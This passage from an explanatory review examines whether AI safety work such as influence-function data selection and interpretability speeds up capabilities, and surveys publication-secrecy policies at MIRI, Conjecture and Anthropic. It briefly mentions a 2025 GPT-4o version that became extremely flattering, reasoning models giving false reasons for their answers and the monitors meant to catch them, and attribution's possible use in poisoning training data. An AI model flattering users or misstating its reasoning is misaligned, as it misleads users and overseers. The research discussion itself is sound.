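In models with up to a billion parameters, this reduced toxicity by a factor of about 4 to 10, depending on the measure. The table compares it with other methods on Pythia-1B. The middle column gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic.

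| Method | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Removing documents flagged by a toxicity classifier | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| DPO after ordinary training | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide was by far the most effective of these methods, but it raised perplexity by 19%, nearly as large a percentage increase as deleting half the documents caused in the smaller model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the increase was 29%. Coalson and colleagues expect the damage to shrink with more training data. When they used the method to fine-tune finished models, perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

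The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from attribution. The toxicity classifier only removed text, whereas IF-Guide trained the model against the text it selected. A classifier that needs little compute might have done as well if it had picked out toxic tokens for the same penalty. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* and add that nobody has tested whether the selection rule works on a different collection of text.

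IF-Guide is a safety method that made the models slightly worse at predicting text, so it isn't a case of spillover. However, one of its findings is useful for any kind of data selection. Tokens chosen with the 160-million-parameter model worked nearly as well for larger models as tokens chosen with the larger models themselves. Scoring a billion tokens on one high-end GPU took 145 hours with Llama-3.2-1B, but only 7.5 hours with the small model and faster arithmetic.

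### Selecting examples for a particular skill

A researcher can look for useful text instead of toxic text by changing only the test examples. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) did this for supervised fine-tuning. It started with a handful of examples of the desired skill and about 270,000 instructions and answers from public collections, then selected the 5% of the collection that should help most with that skill.

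LESS is one of the methods that leave out the curvature. It briefly trains a low-rank adapter on a random sample, saves it at four points and compares gradients at each one. With η for the learning rate, the score of a training example z is

score(z) = Σ η × cosine(gradient on the target examples, training update from z)

where the sum runs over the four saved points. The cosine measures whether two vectors point the same way, regardless of their length. This detail is important because short answers tend to have larger gradients, and without the correction LESS would mostly select short answers. It also compresses every gradient to 8,192 numbers.

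The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU, BBH and TydiQA, which tests reading comprehension in nine languages. Mistral-7B is an open model from the French company Mistral.

| Model and test | All of the data | Random 5% | 5% chosen by LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, TydiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
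| Mistral-7B, TydiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B, BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 |

LESS beat random selection every time, and for Mistral-7B it also beat training on the full collection. Some of its advantage over the full collection doesn't come from attribution, since a random 5% also beat the full collection on BBH. On Llama-2-7B, LESS scored between 1.7 and 3.5 points higher than the best of three methods that match examples by their words or by the model's activations. When the target was a Bengali question about a short passage, the word-matching method chose unrelated tasks in Bengali, while LESS chose an English question that also had to be answered from a passage.

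With LESS, small models could also choose data for large ones. Even Pythia-14M made useful selections for much bigger Pythia models, although it could not do the tasks itself. But computing the gradients for Llama-2-7B took 48 hours on one GPU. Xia and colleagues say a developer needs to do this only once and can reuse the results for many target skills. LESS is therefore mainly a way to get a better specialist model, and it doesn't necessarily save computation.

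### Choosing text for pretraining

Pretraining uses much more computation than fine-tuning, so better pretraining data could save more. In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) tried to predict how a model's loss depends on which documents are in its training set. Their predictor adds up a fixed effect for each document, so the predicted best training set of a given size consists of the documents with the most helpful scores. They estimated these effects with four 125-million-parameter models, using C4, a public collection of web text, and three target tests covering word prediction, reading comprehension and general knowledge.

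They then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on the selected text. On average over 15 benchmarks, the 1.3-billion-parameter model matched a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on randomly chosen text with twice the computation. Removing near-duplicates didn't beat random selection, and neither did two methods that select text resembling sources such as Wikipedia and books. One of those methods had helped to choose the training data for GPT-3 and Google's PaLM.

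The improvement was uneven. Accuracy on one reading test rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, while accuracy on a test of everyday situations fell from 44.9% to 42.3%. The selected documents also didn't look like good training material. Those chosen for the reading test SQuAD included a sofa advertisement that happened to pose a question.

The factor of two doesn't include the computation needed to choose the text. C4 contains about 217 million slices of 1,024 tokens. If every slice passes once through all four small models, scoring the collection takes roughly three times as much computation as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Engstrom and colleagues argue that this is reasonable in practice because most commercial models are far larger than the scoring models and because developers can reuse the scores.

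*MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) includes the computation used to select data in its results. Every 10,000 training steps, the method takes a sample of documents, trains the current model on each one for a single step and measures how much the model's loss on Lambada changes. BERT, a small and older language model, learns to predict these changes from the text. BERT then scores the whole collection, and the method draws 20% of it for the next stage, weighted by score.

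The table gives average accuracy on nine tests after training on 25 billion tokens. Computation includes selection and is relative to random choice.

| Method | Accuracy, 410M model | Computation | Accuracy, 1B model | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 44.5% | 1.00 | 46.4% | 1.00 |
| Removing near-duplicates | 45.2% | 1.23 | 47.1% | 1.08 |
| DsDm | 44.9% | 1.69 | 46.7% | 1.25 |
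| Quality ratings learned from GPT-3.5 | 45.2% | 4.15 | 46.9% | 2.13 |
| LESS | 44.6% | 38.8 | not tested | not tested |
| MATES | 45.8% | 1.28 | 47.5% | 1.13 |

MATES was the most accurate at both sizes. With it, the 1-billion-parameter model matched the accuracy of random selection using 43% of the total computation. LESS, which Xia's group had designed for much smaller collections, took almost 39 times as much computation as random selection and gained only 0.1 points. DsDm gained 0.3 to 0.4 points, though Lambada was its only target here.

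These differences are small, and Yu and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.4 points for most of the averages. Removing near-duplicates, which requires no attribution, achieved more than half of MATES's gain. The saving in computation looks much larger than the gain in accuracy because accuracy rises slowly towards the end of training, when gaining one point may take a large part of the run.

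### Why useful text stops being useful

How much a document helps in training depends on what the model has already learned. A simple explanation of fractions may help a lot the first time and add nothing after a thousand similar ones, while a proof that uses fractions may be useless until the model has learned about fractions. The documents that contributed most to a model's present abilities are therefore not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

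Yu and colleagues found that the influence of individual documents on their 1-billion-parameter model changed during training. They ranked 80,000 documents by influence at several points. A narrative passage that ranked first after 10,000 steps had dropped below 6,000th place after 20,000. An account of an American football game ranked second after 20,000 steps but below 22,000th after 30,000. In a separate test, models trained on text that had been scored only once, early or late in a run, did worse than models trained with MATES, the group's method, which updates the scores during training.

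According to Matlin and colleagues, a developer needs to know the effect of a change in the data given the current model, the rest of the training mixture and the remaining budget. An influence score for a finished model fixes all three at the values they had in a completed run. The budget can also change which data is better. Matlin and colleagues cite training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters in which carefully filtered text gave better results at first, but unfiltered text overtook it once the filtered text had to be repeated.

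Documents also affect one another's value. LESS and DsDm add up separate scores, so two copies of a useful document count as twice as useful. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, score whole sets of documents instead. In simplified form, with uᵢ for the direction in which document i moves the model's parameters, the predicted value of a set is

value = Σ relevance of i − λ × (length of Σ uᵢ)²

Suppose two documents each have a relevance of 3, and λ is 0.5. If both move the parameters by (1, 0), the sum is (2, 0), which has a squared length of 4, so the pair is worth 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. If the second document moves them by (0, 1) instead, the sum is (1, 1), which has a squared length of 2, so the pair is worth 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5. GRASP therefore gives a higher value to equally relevant documents that move the parameters in different directions.

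To test the predictions, Min's group trained a 50-million-parameter model on each of many subsets of a 10-billion-token collection and ranked the subsets by the actual results. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.36 for GRASP over five question-answering benchmarks. It was 0.17 for TracIn, an older method based on similar gradients, and 0.12 for TRAK, which uses compressed gradients. Preparing GRASP's scores took about a quarter of a day, compared with 2.2 days for either older method.

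The better predictions had only a modest effect when Min and colleagues trained larger models, with 1 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens each. Compared with random selection, GRASP reduced perplexity from 19.4 to 19.0 and raised accuracy on a set of science questions from 32% to 34%. Accurate scores for sets of documents may be necessary for good selection, but they evidently don't guarantee a large gain.

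### How far to trust the estimates

Even GRASP's correlation of 0.36 is far from a perfect 1, and the older methods barely predicted which subsets would work best. There are theoretical reasons to expect errors. The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training large models before that point, and the standard corrections change what the formula measures. The formula also estimates the effect of removing a document, which can appear different when a model is trained twice on the same data with different random choices.

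Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions are a poor match for the effect of retraining. The functions approximate something closer to a small adjustment around the finished model's parameters. Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss abrupt changes in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. Induction heads form abruptly, so influence functions could fail on one of the few mechanisms that researchers understand well.

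Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, designed a direct test of data attribution methods. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept the test cases that only the first model got right, because it had presumably learned to handle them from the removed sentences. A good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

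To isolate the property, the researchers compared each training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", with its influence on an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". The influence methods did best on sentences like "There are few cars", where up to 86% of the ten most influential training sentences contained the same construction. The best result was 51% for two other constructions and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". A standard keyword search found the reflexives every time but did no better than the best influence method on any of the other constructions.

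Facts were harder. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and at most 26% did in models trained on Wikipedia. The method closest to EK-FAC was the most reliable overall, and the one that ignored curvature was the least reliable.

Some of the mismatches were reasonable. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" might teach the model something relevant, and most of the influential sentences without the exact construction had some connection of this kind. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore conclude that influence functions work on average. A developer choosing billions of tokens can tolerate many individual errors as long as the selected text is better overall. But a safety researcher who wants to know where a particular dangerous behaviour came from needs individual estimates to be much more reliable. Unreliable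 estimates may thus be less of an obstacle to using attribution for capability than for safety.

### The case for steering pretraining

Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should use attribution to choose pretraining data. Because a ranking applies to only one model and one collection of text, they want researchers to identify what the influential documents have in common and turn that property into a rule for choosing new text, rather than follow the ranking directly. If step-by-step explanations turned out to help with mathematics, for example, a developer could train a lightweight classifier to find more of them without computing further gradients for attribution.

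Such an explanation could easily be wrong. Influential documents might share a topic, a source or a style, and any of these could be the real reason they help. Matlin and colleagues also warn that a successful change to the data doesn't prove that the explanation behind it was correct. They report no experiments of their own and propose a test that could refute their position:

1. Researchers compute attribution on one collection of about 10 billion tokens and derive a rule from the results.
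2. They apply the rule to a separate collection that played no part in finding it, and train a 1-billion-parameter model on the selected text.
3. They train competing models on text chosen by cheaper methods, such as quality classifiers or a small model's perplexity.
4. Every method gets the same total budget, and the cost of discovering the rule counts towards it.

The last condition is the strictest. Suppose discovering the rule takes 30 days of computing, training takes 100, and the competing classifier takes 2 days to choose its text. The model trained on the classifier's text would then get 28 extra days of training. The rule passes only if its model still does significantly better on new tests of the target ability, without appreciable harm to other abilities. If the rule fails on two different abilities, Matlin and colleagues would accept that they were wrong at that scale.

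None of the earlier studies has passed this test. DsDm's headline comparison leaves out the computation used for scoring. GRASP gave every model the same amount of training, but didn't give rival methods extra training to make up for using less computation on selection. MATES comes closest because it counts all of the computation. At 1 billion parameters, it beat near-duplicate removal by 0.4 points while using about 4% more computation. But it scored the same collection that the model was learning from, and nobody has extracted a general rule from BERT's scores.

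The proposal is a clear example of people close to AI safety trying to make models more capable. Some of the researchers had support from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The researchers also want attribution to help with safety audits, and they acknowledge that it could help someone poison a model's training data.

### Use by large developers

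In the selection studies described here, the largest models trained on selected data were far smaller than frontier models, with 1.3 billion parameters in pretraining and 13 billion in fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues say it is unclear how well their method would work on production models. A frontier developer would still have good reason to try it, because scoring text with a small model takes the same amount of computation however large the final model is, so selection takes up a smaller share of the total as models grow. In Yu's experiments, that share fell from 22% for the smaller model to 12% for the larger.

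Developers of frontier models disclose so little about their training data that it is unclear whether any of them selects pretraining text by influence. Engstrom and colleagues associated GPT-3 and PaLM with methods that select text for its resemblance to trusted sources, which requires no attribution, but those models date from 2020 and 2022.

Even if a developer did use influence-based selection, little of the credit would go to the safety work. LESS adapts a 2020 method for finding mislabelled examples. DsDm builds on earlier research on predicting a model's behaviour from its training set, which people had used to detect tampered data and leaked test questions. All these uses concern reliability, which is at least close to safety. But DsDm doesn't cite the Anthropic study, and LESS cites it as evidence that influence functions take a lot of compute. Both papers came out within six months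 of the study and used approximations from elsewhere that need less compute, so these selection methods would very probably have appeared at about the same time without it.

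## The debate over publishing interpretability work

Safety researchers can limit spillover by choosing what to study and what to publish. In spring 2023, after H3 had drawn on Anthropic's induction-heads study, several of them debated publicly whether to keep some interpretability findings private. Some wanted a trusted group to withhold anything that could advance the best models. Others thought secrecy would do more harm than the spillover. Since then, a model near the frontier has used a layer that came partly from interpretability work, but it is still hard to find a published result that made a major advance happen much sooner.

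### Soares's case for closing some research

The best-known argument for secrecy comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment non-profit. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares supports interpretability, calling it some of the best research that many people can pursue in small steps, but wants researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance the capabilities of the best models.

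People who learn enough about models to make a real difference to safety will probably find out how to improve them along the way, before the safety problem is solved. They would need to start keeping their work private before they find out. In 2023, Soares guessed that interpretability research was not close to such an insight, and that secrecy would slow the field's growth. Soares proposed a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to make frontier AI more capable. Soares also thought it much more important for direct capability researchers to keep their work private.

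A large network would be hard to keep closed. Conjecture, an AI safety company, calculated the risk of a leak among its own staff in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). (An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread.) If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is a 21% chance that all 30 will. If each has a 99% chance, it is 74%. By the same calculation, a network of 200 people who are each 99% reliable has only a 13% chance of avoiding any leak. The calculation treats every leak as equally serious, and many would do little damage, but it suggests that Soares's network could delay the spread of an important idea more easily than prevent it.

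The commenter 1a3orn replied to Soares that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine interpretability as a search for one big insight. 1a3orn argued that if it is mostly about building good tools, the tools need thousands of users who complain about them and make small improvements, as happened with the open software that most AI researchers use. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if it meant everyone could easily look inside their models. Another reply was that if cautious researchers hold back, the fastest systems will come from people who expect no problems with alignment.

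### Deciding result by result

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two alignment researchers who collected opinions from the field in April 2023, thought that no general rule would work and that the decision depends mainly on how much a result helps alignment compared with how much it could help capabilities. They said a finding might advance capabilities by improving a model directly, inspiring someone else's design, or giving developers a tool that speeds up ordinary work, such as a quick test of whether fine-tuning has taught a model a certain concept. They knew of no case of direct improvement, but they cited two recent papers as examples of inspiration, whose authors had confirmed to them that the induction-heads study was a core motivation.

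Their advice comes down to four considerations:

- **The kind of result.** A basic insight into how networks work carries the most risk, because it could change architectures or training. Detection methods such as probes seem to carry less, and a further example of something already known, such as one more circuit, carries very little.
- **The audience.** A private draft reaches a few trusted people. A post on an alignment forum reaches mostly people who care about alignment, while most readers of a conference paper care more about capabilities.
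- **Reversibility.** Nobody can take back an idea once it is on the internet.
- **Experience.** A junior researcher who is unsure should ask someone senior, and shouldn't worry much about a first project.

Hobbhahn and Chan also warn that a few findings account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so a record of harmless publications is weak evidence that publishing is safe. For example, if one finding in 50 were seriously useful to capability researchers, someone who published five findings would still have about a 90% chance of doing no serious harm.

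A hypothetical case shows how the criteria work. A group wants to catch reasoning models that give false reasons for their answers, and uses an open model with 8 billion parameters to find a quick way to measure which earlier sentences an answer depends on. A monitor could compare those sentences with the model's stated reasons, so the benefit to alignment is considerable. The method also needs testing on many models, which the group can't do alone. As a detection method, it belongs in one of the less risky categories, but a developer could also use the measurement to decide which sentences to reward during training. Trying this would take only a few lines of code.

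Under these criteria, the group should first send a draft to a few people who work on monitoring, and ask one of them to try the method as a training signal. If accuracy rises by a point or two, the group can publish. If training becomes twice as fast, it should keep the draft private and seek senior advice. The criteria don't cover what to do about gains in between, and careful people could easily disagree about them.

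Similarly, another group soon turned the 2025 work on thought anchors into a training method that produced a modest gain. Other researchers found much the same pattern using a different method, so keeping the original finding private would probably have delayed the training method by months at most.

Some researchers thought that risks should be weighed before the work is done, since the decision to publish comes too late. Stephen Casper, whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, argued that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Many techniques for making a network easier to interpret also make it worse at its task, as Casper also pointed out, so safety researchers have little reason to keep those techniques private.

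### Who gains more from a shared finding

Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, and both sides of the debate cited this in their arguments. James Payor, who took part in the online discussion, argued that improving a model is easier than understanding it and attracts more people, attention and money, so a published insight does more for capabilities than for interpretability. Payor admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits but thought its publication had probably been harmful, because it had also inspired architectures such as Hyena. Payor preferred to recruit people through invitation-only workshops.

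Another participant drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that interpretability has so few researchers that one useful paper can noticeably speed up the field. The same paper would make little difference to capability research, which has many other sources of ideas.

A hypothetical example helps show why they disagree. Suppose there are 200 interpretability researchers and 20,000 capability researchers, and that half of the interpretability researchers and 2% of the capability researchers use a finding that saves each of them a month's work.

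| | Interpretability | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 200 | 20,000 |
| Researchers who use the finding | 100 | 400 |
| Months of work saved | 100 | 400 |
| Share of the field's work that year | 4.2% | 0.17% |

Capability research gains four times as many months as interpretability does, but interpretability speeds up by 25 times as large a percentage. The percentages matter more to someone who wants understanding to catch up with capabilities, and the months matter more to someone who mainly wants more time before very powerful systems arrive. Capability research would speed up by the larger percentage only if more than half of capability researchers could use the finding, which is possible for a basic insight into transformers but unlikely for most findings in this field.

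Neel Nanda, who defended training on model internals three years later, wanted a large field that includes academics and people who are excited about capabilities. Nanda accepted that such a field would cause some capability gains, and called "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. Nanda argued that trying to foresee every indirect effect would paralyse researchers, especially newcomers, whose first projects are unlikely to produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities. Nanda still thought it worth asking whether a result would directly help a capability researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. But Nanda cared more about the field's culture than about publication rules, and would be sad to see interpretability researchers gain status mainly by making models better.

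An academic at the University of Melbourne added a practical argument for openness. Colleagues in the same department were already publishing many papers that safety researchers would call capability work. They might switch to interpretability if it were interesting or prestigious, but they would not join a field where they were told to keep quiet. Since they would publish either way, the academic preferred that they publish interpretability work.

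### Whether interpretability improves models

Much of this debate assumes that interpretability can improve models substantially. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), by a forum writer known as plex, argues that this is one reason the work is so popular. The space race took 4.4% of the United States' federal budget at its peak, and landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon requires much the same technology as hitting a chosen city. Similarly, plex suggests that AI companies may support interpretability partly because it helps them find inefficiencies in their models.

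One commenter replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. The commenter gave little weight to papers introducing new techniques, considering them poor evidence that the techniques are any good. The commenter argued that interpretability is popular because, unlike most alignment research, it offers well-defined projects with quick feedback, and that its uselessness for capabilities may even have made it less popular.

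Someone else offered to bet against this, arguing that the explanatory work of Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, had shaped how many people think about neural networks. They compared it to a good linear algebra textbook, which improves a field even though nobody can name a result that came from it. The commenter answered that the most important intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere, but couldn't say much about the details. In the 2023 discussion, two people had tried to arrange a bet on whether good engineers would put any of Olah's interpretability pieces among the ten best things to read, but they couldn't agree on the odds.

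The 2024 commenter also relied on the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's term for the idea that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat systems that people design around their own knowledge of a problem. A researcher who studies a model's mechanisms and builds what they find into the next model could be making the same mistake as the designers of those systems. The commenter conceded that interpretability would probably start to help as it improved, but wasn't sure it would ever help more than working on capabilities directly.

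Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, answers this argument in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), written for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. He argues that a change based on analysis doesn't have to build human knowledge into the model. Early transformers, for example, gave each position in the text its own fixed code. More computing power would not have fixed this scheme, but researchers studied how it failed and found better ways to represent position, which helped make today's very long context windows possible. The new schemes contain no facts about language, so they scale as well as any other general method.

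Potts lists several other improvements that came from analysis. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of explaining an image classifier's decisions to build a better classifier. H3 came partly from research on induction heads. The discovery that some image models use spare positions as scratch space led to a design with dedicated "register" tokens. Potts also counts the long study of attention's oddities, including informal experiments that many people would call engineering.

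The claim that interpretability improves models is hard to deny under a definition this broad, because nearly all deliberate improvement involves some analysis. But that claim is little help in deciding what safety researchers should publish. Zeiler and Fergus weren't doing safety research, and neither were most of the people who worked on position codes. The list is evidence that understanding can improve models, but not that safety researchers' papers have improved them much.

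Potts is less confident about safety and finds no success story there. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system's instructions. As far as the public knows, no study of the model's internals warned of the problem or helped fix it. This is awkward for anyone applying Hobbhahn and Chan's test, because the documented benefits to capabilities outnumber those to safety. Potts recommends that the field produce more concrete improvements to models and depend less on AI safety as its purpose, which is close to the culture Nanda had hoped to avoid.

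### Claims that recent results have changed

The 2024 commenter expected papers on lower-compute substitutes for attention to be worthless by default. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 now use such substitutes, so it no longer works to argue against secrecy on the grounds that interpretability-inspired designs would never reach a leading model. The narrower claim that interpretability has made no *major counterfactual* contribution still looks right, because most of the ideas behind these substitutes predate Anthropic's induction-heads study.

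Hobbhahn and Chan's low risk rating for detection methods has held up less well. Goodfire turned probes that detect false claims into a cheap reward signal. The gain in accuracy was modest, but the project shows that a detector can be used for training without any new insight into how networks work. The type of result is therefore a poor guide to its risk. Nanda had guessed in 2023 that using interpretability to guide training would easily help both capabilities and alignment, and thought this was important to test.

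One person discussing Soares's post relayed a prediction that researchers would turn to interpretability for ideas as models became too expensive to improve by trial and error. The evidence is mixed. Moonshot used recall tests that came partly from interpretability, but it chose the proportion of full-attention layers by trial and error on small models.

The largest risk that people discussed in 2023 now seems further away. One researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought that alignment required understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. That knowledge would probably also bring enormous capability gains. On this view, interpretability had been harmless only because it was not yet good enough to be useful. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind has since given up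 ambitious reverse-engineering and now looks for problems on which it can measure progress. If complete understanding is out of reach for now, the greatest dangers and benefits of publishing it are too.

Secrecy among cautious researchers would also achieve less now than it might have in 2023. Researchers then mostly worried that someone else would use their findings to make AI more capable. Now some interpretability researchers do this themselves. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* presents the field as the way to replace powerful but unreliable AI with systems that people design intentionally. If a safety group withholds a useful finding, a company like Goodfire may discover it anyway.

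### MIRI and Conjecture

MIRI adopted a strict publication policy long before the argument about H3. In *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018), Soares, then its executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic questions, such as how to aim a powerful system at a chosen task, and was not studying small language models.

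Soares explained the risk with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation but doesn't make the calculation faster, so publishing a discovery like it would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to developing methods that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its insights would resemble, and the consequences might take five or ten years to appear.

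The policy was also meant to help researchers think. They had noticed that they avoided ideas whose possible misuse they had not yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep discussions private. MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise funds and get outside feedback, but thought it would speed up research overall.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's move to secrecy would be useful if only because it would show others the consequences. Others have learned little from it so far. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The programme might have failed in public too, so its failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. Outsiders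 also can't judge whether the unpublished results would have helped anyone build more capable systems.

That update ranked policy and public communication above research and did not mention the disclosure rule. According to its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI later stopped supporting its team for theoretical work on agents but still sponsored some alignment research. In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI contrasted its earlier alignment papers with its recent governance research and a book. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that its governance team has published six papers for a workshop at a large machine learning conference. Most of what MIRI now produces is intended for the public, whether or not the 2018 rule still applies.

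Conjecture's policy was more detailed and dealt directly with language models. Conjecture sorted its projects into three levels:

- Only people on a written list could know about a secret project.
- Members of named groups, such as another safety organisation, could know about a private one.
- Anyone could know about a public one.

Under Conjecture's policy, a project that could conceivably lead to capability progress would start as secret. To make a private project public, everyone working on it had to agree, along with a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Conjecture was considering Paul Christiano and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, for this role. Anyone who leaked a secret on purpose would lose their job.

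Conjecture's rules covered published work as well as new discoveries. Employees were not to reveal that the company was interested in a published technique for training networks faster, because its interest might draw attention to the technique. This precaution is sensible if many good ideas in the literature have gone unnoticed. The delta rule, for example, might have benefited from such attention.

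Conjecture's website still had a later version of the policy, *Information Hazard Policy*, which names Connor Leahy as the person with access to every secret. The policy may be out of date, because Leahy stopped running the company in 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and now works for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI. Conjecture also says it builds its own language models, so secrecy protects its commercial interests as well as the public.

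### Anthropic and EleutherAI

Anthropic has no default for or against publishing research. Olah explained in 2023 that the company regards no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and formally reviews difficult cases. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to describe in detail what Anthropic considers safe, so outsiders can't tell how often the review stops a paper. The induction-heads study came out before H3 showed how others could use it.

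Anthropic has good reasons to want outside help. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that many of AI's risks arise because nobody understands how models work, and that they would be much easier to deal with if people did. But withholding a finding has a different effect at Anthropic than at MIRI, because Anthropic can still use the finding to improve its own models while keeping it from competitors. Participants in the 2023 discussion disagreed about how much pressure the company puts on its interpretability team to produce such findings. One thought the pressure was substantial, while another believed the team chose its research almost independently.

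Leahy, who co-founded EleutherAI before starting Conjecture, denied that it ever had a policy of publishing everything, although people often assume it did. He said that EleutherAI, which released GPT-J and Pythia, chose projects that it considered good to pursue in public, and would not have released a model larger than any before it or better than the best existing one. This limit matters to the case for openness because academics can study a model well behind the frontier, while the leading companies can learn little from it about how to build a better one. Leahy also acknowledged that a public community found it hard to contain a risky discovery, and this experience was one reason for Conjecture's stricter rules.

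### Whether small open models change the decision

When researchers use a downloadable model, other people can check their work. Anyone with the same Qwen model can repeat the test in which adding the word "To" produced most of a steering vector's gain. In the Gemini project, Google's own team had to find the labelling error behind one apparent improvement, because outsiders had no access to the activations. Olah has said that a bug in a software library also led Anthropic's researchers to misunderstand the induction heads in one of their early two-layer models.

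Open models also make findings easier to reuse. The study of thought anchors and the training method based on it used different sizes of DeepSeek's distilled models, so the method's developers could start from models very similar to those in the original experiments. But findings from closed models can be reused too. Anthropic never released the models in its induction-heads study, and H3's designers built on the finding using only the published description.

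Secrecy also works less well for a finding about an open model, because anyone can download the model and make the same discovery. If several groups are studying the same Qwen model, withholding a finding may delay the others by only a few months. A company that finds something in its own unreleased model can keep the finding secret for much longer.

Frontier developers employ the people best able to turn a small-model result into a better frontier model. These developers already have their own small models, and the staff and computing power to test ideas on them, so a new open model gives them little that they lacked. The same model may be a university group's only chance to look inside a modern language model. Smaller developers also benefit, including companies that might catch up with the leaders, but the people who gain the most access are mostly those who couldn't have trained a frontier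 model.

Publishing therefore seems the better default for most findings about small open models. Soares's concern still applies to a large gain that is easy to copy and that nobody else is close to finding, but none of the methods in the earlier cases clearly fits that description.

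## Measuring and disclosing capability gains

Researchers deciding whether to publish a safety method need some idea of how much it could improve models' general capabilities. Two existing tools can help: a questionnaire that researchers complete about their own paper, and a statistical check on whether a safety benchmark mostly measures how capable a model is. Neither can establish that a particular method makes models more capable. That requires comparing the same model with and without the method.

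### A questionnaire for safety papers

A safety improvement can raise general capability as a side effect, which Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call a capabilities externality in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They consider its effect on safety uncertain, since a more intelligent model may avoid accidents but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. They advise researchers to improve safety more than capabilities, and advise especially cautious researchers to leave capabilities unchanged. They describe the first aim as improving the ratio between safety and capabilities, but the two have no common unit. If a method makes a model 10 points more honest and 2 points better at mathematics, researchers can't use the ratio to decide whether to publish it.

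Their questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, has 15 questions. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning one that could permanently limit humanity's potential.) Six of the questions concern capabilities. Researchers answer the first two of these in words and tick a box for each of the others that applies:

- Why does the work improve safety more than general capabilities?
- How might it speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer?
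- Does it advance a task that people usually regard as capability research?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or following instructions?
- Among humans, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question?
- Does it improve safety by way of improving other capabilities?

Hendrycks and Mazeika include a completed sheet for *Jiminy Cricket*, their earlier paper about 25 text adventure games with moral labels for players' actions. They argue that the games overlap with an existing collection and so add little for anyone training more capable agents. Under the question about speeding up capabilities, they disclose that they modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently, and that this contributes to capability research. The box for general goals lists efficiency, but they leave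 it empty because the change was a minor part of the project and other tools already gave similar speedups. That is a reasonable judgement of how much difference the change made, but a reader who looked only at the boxes would not learn of the speedup.

The answers also depend on how well researchers foresee later uses of their work. *Representation Engineering* (2023), the source of some of the steering techniques in the earlier cases, states in its sheet that it does not improve general capabilities "in any broad way", because the model stays fixed and only its behaviour is nudged. The harm it does mention is that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder to build it. Two years later, FR-Ponder used techniques from this work to shorten models' reasoning. A fixed model can still be made to use less compute, which the sheet does not mention.

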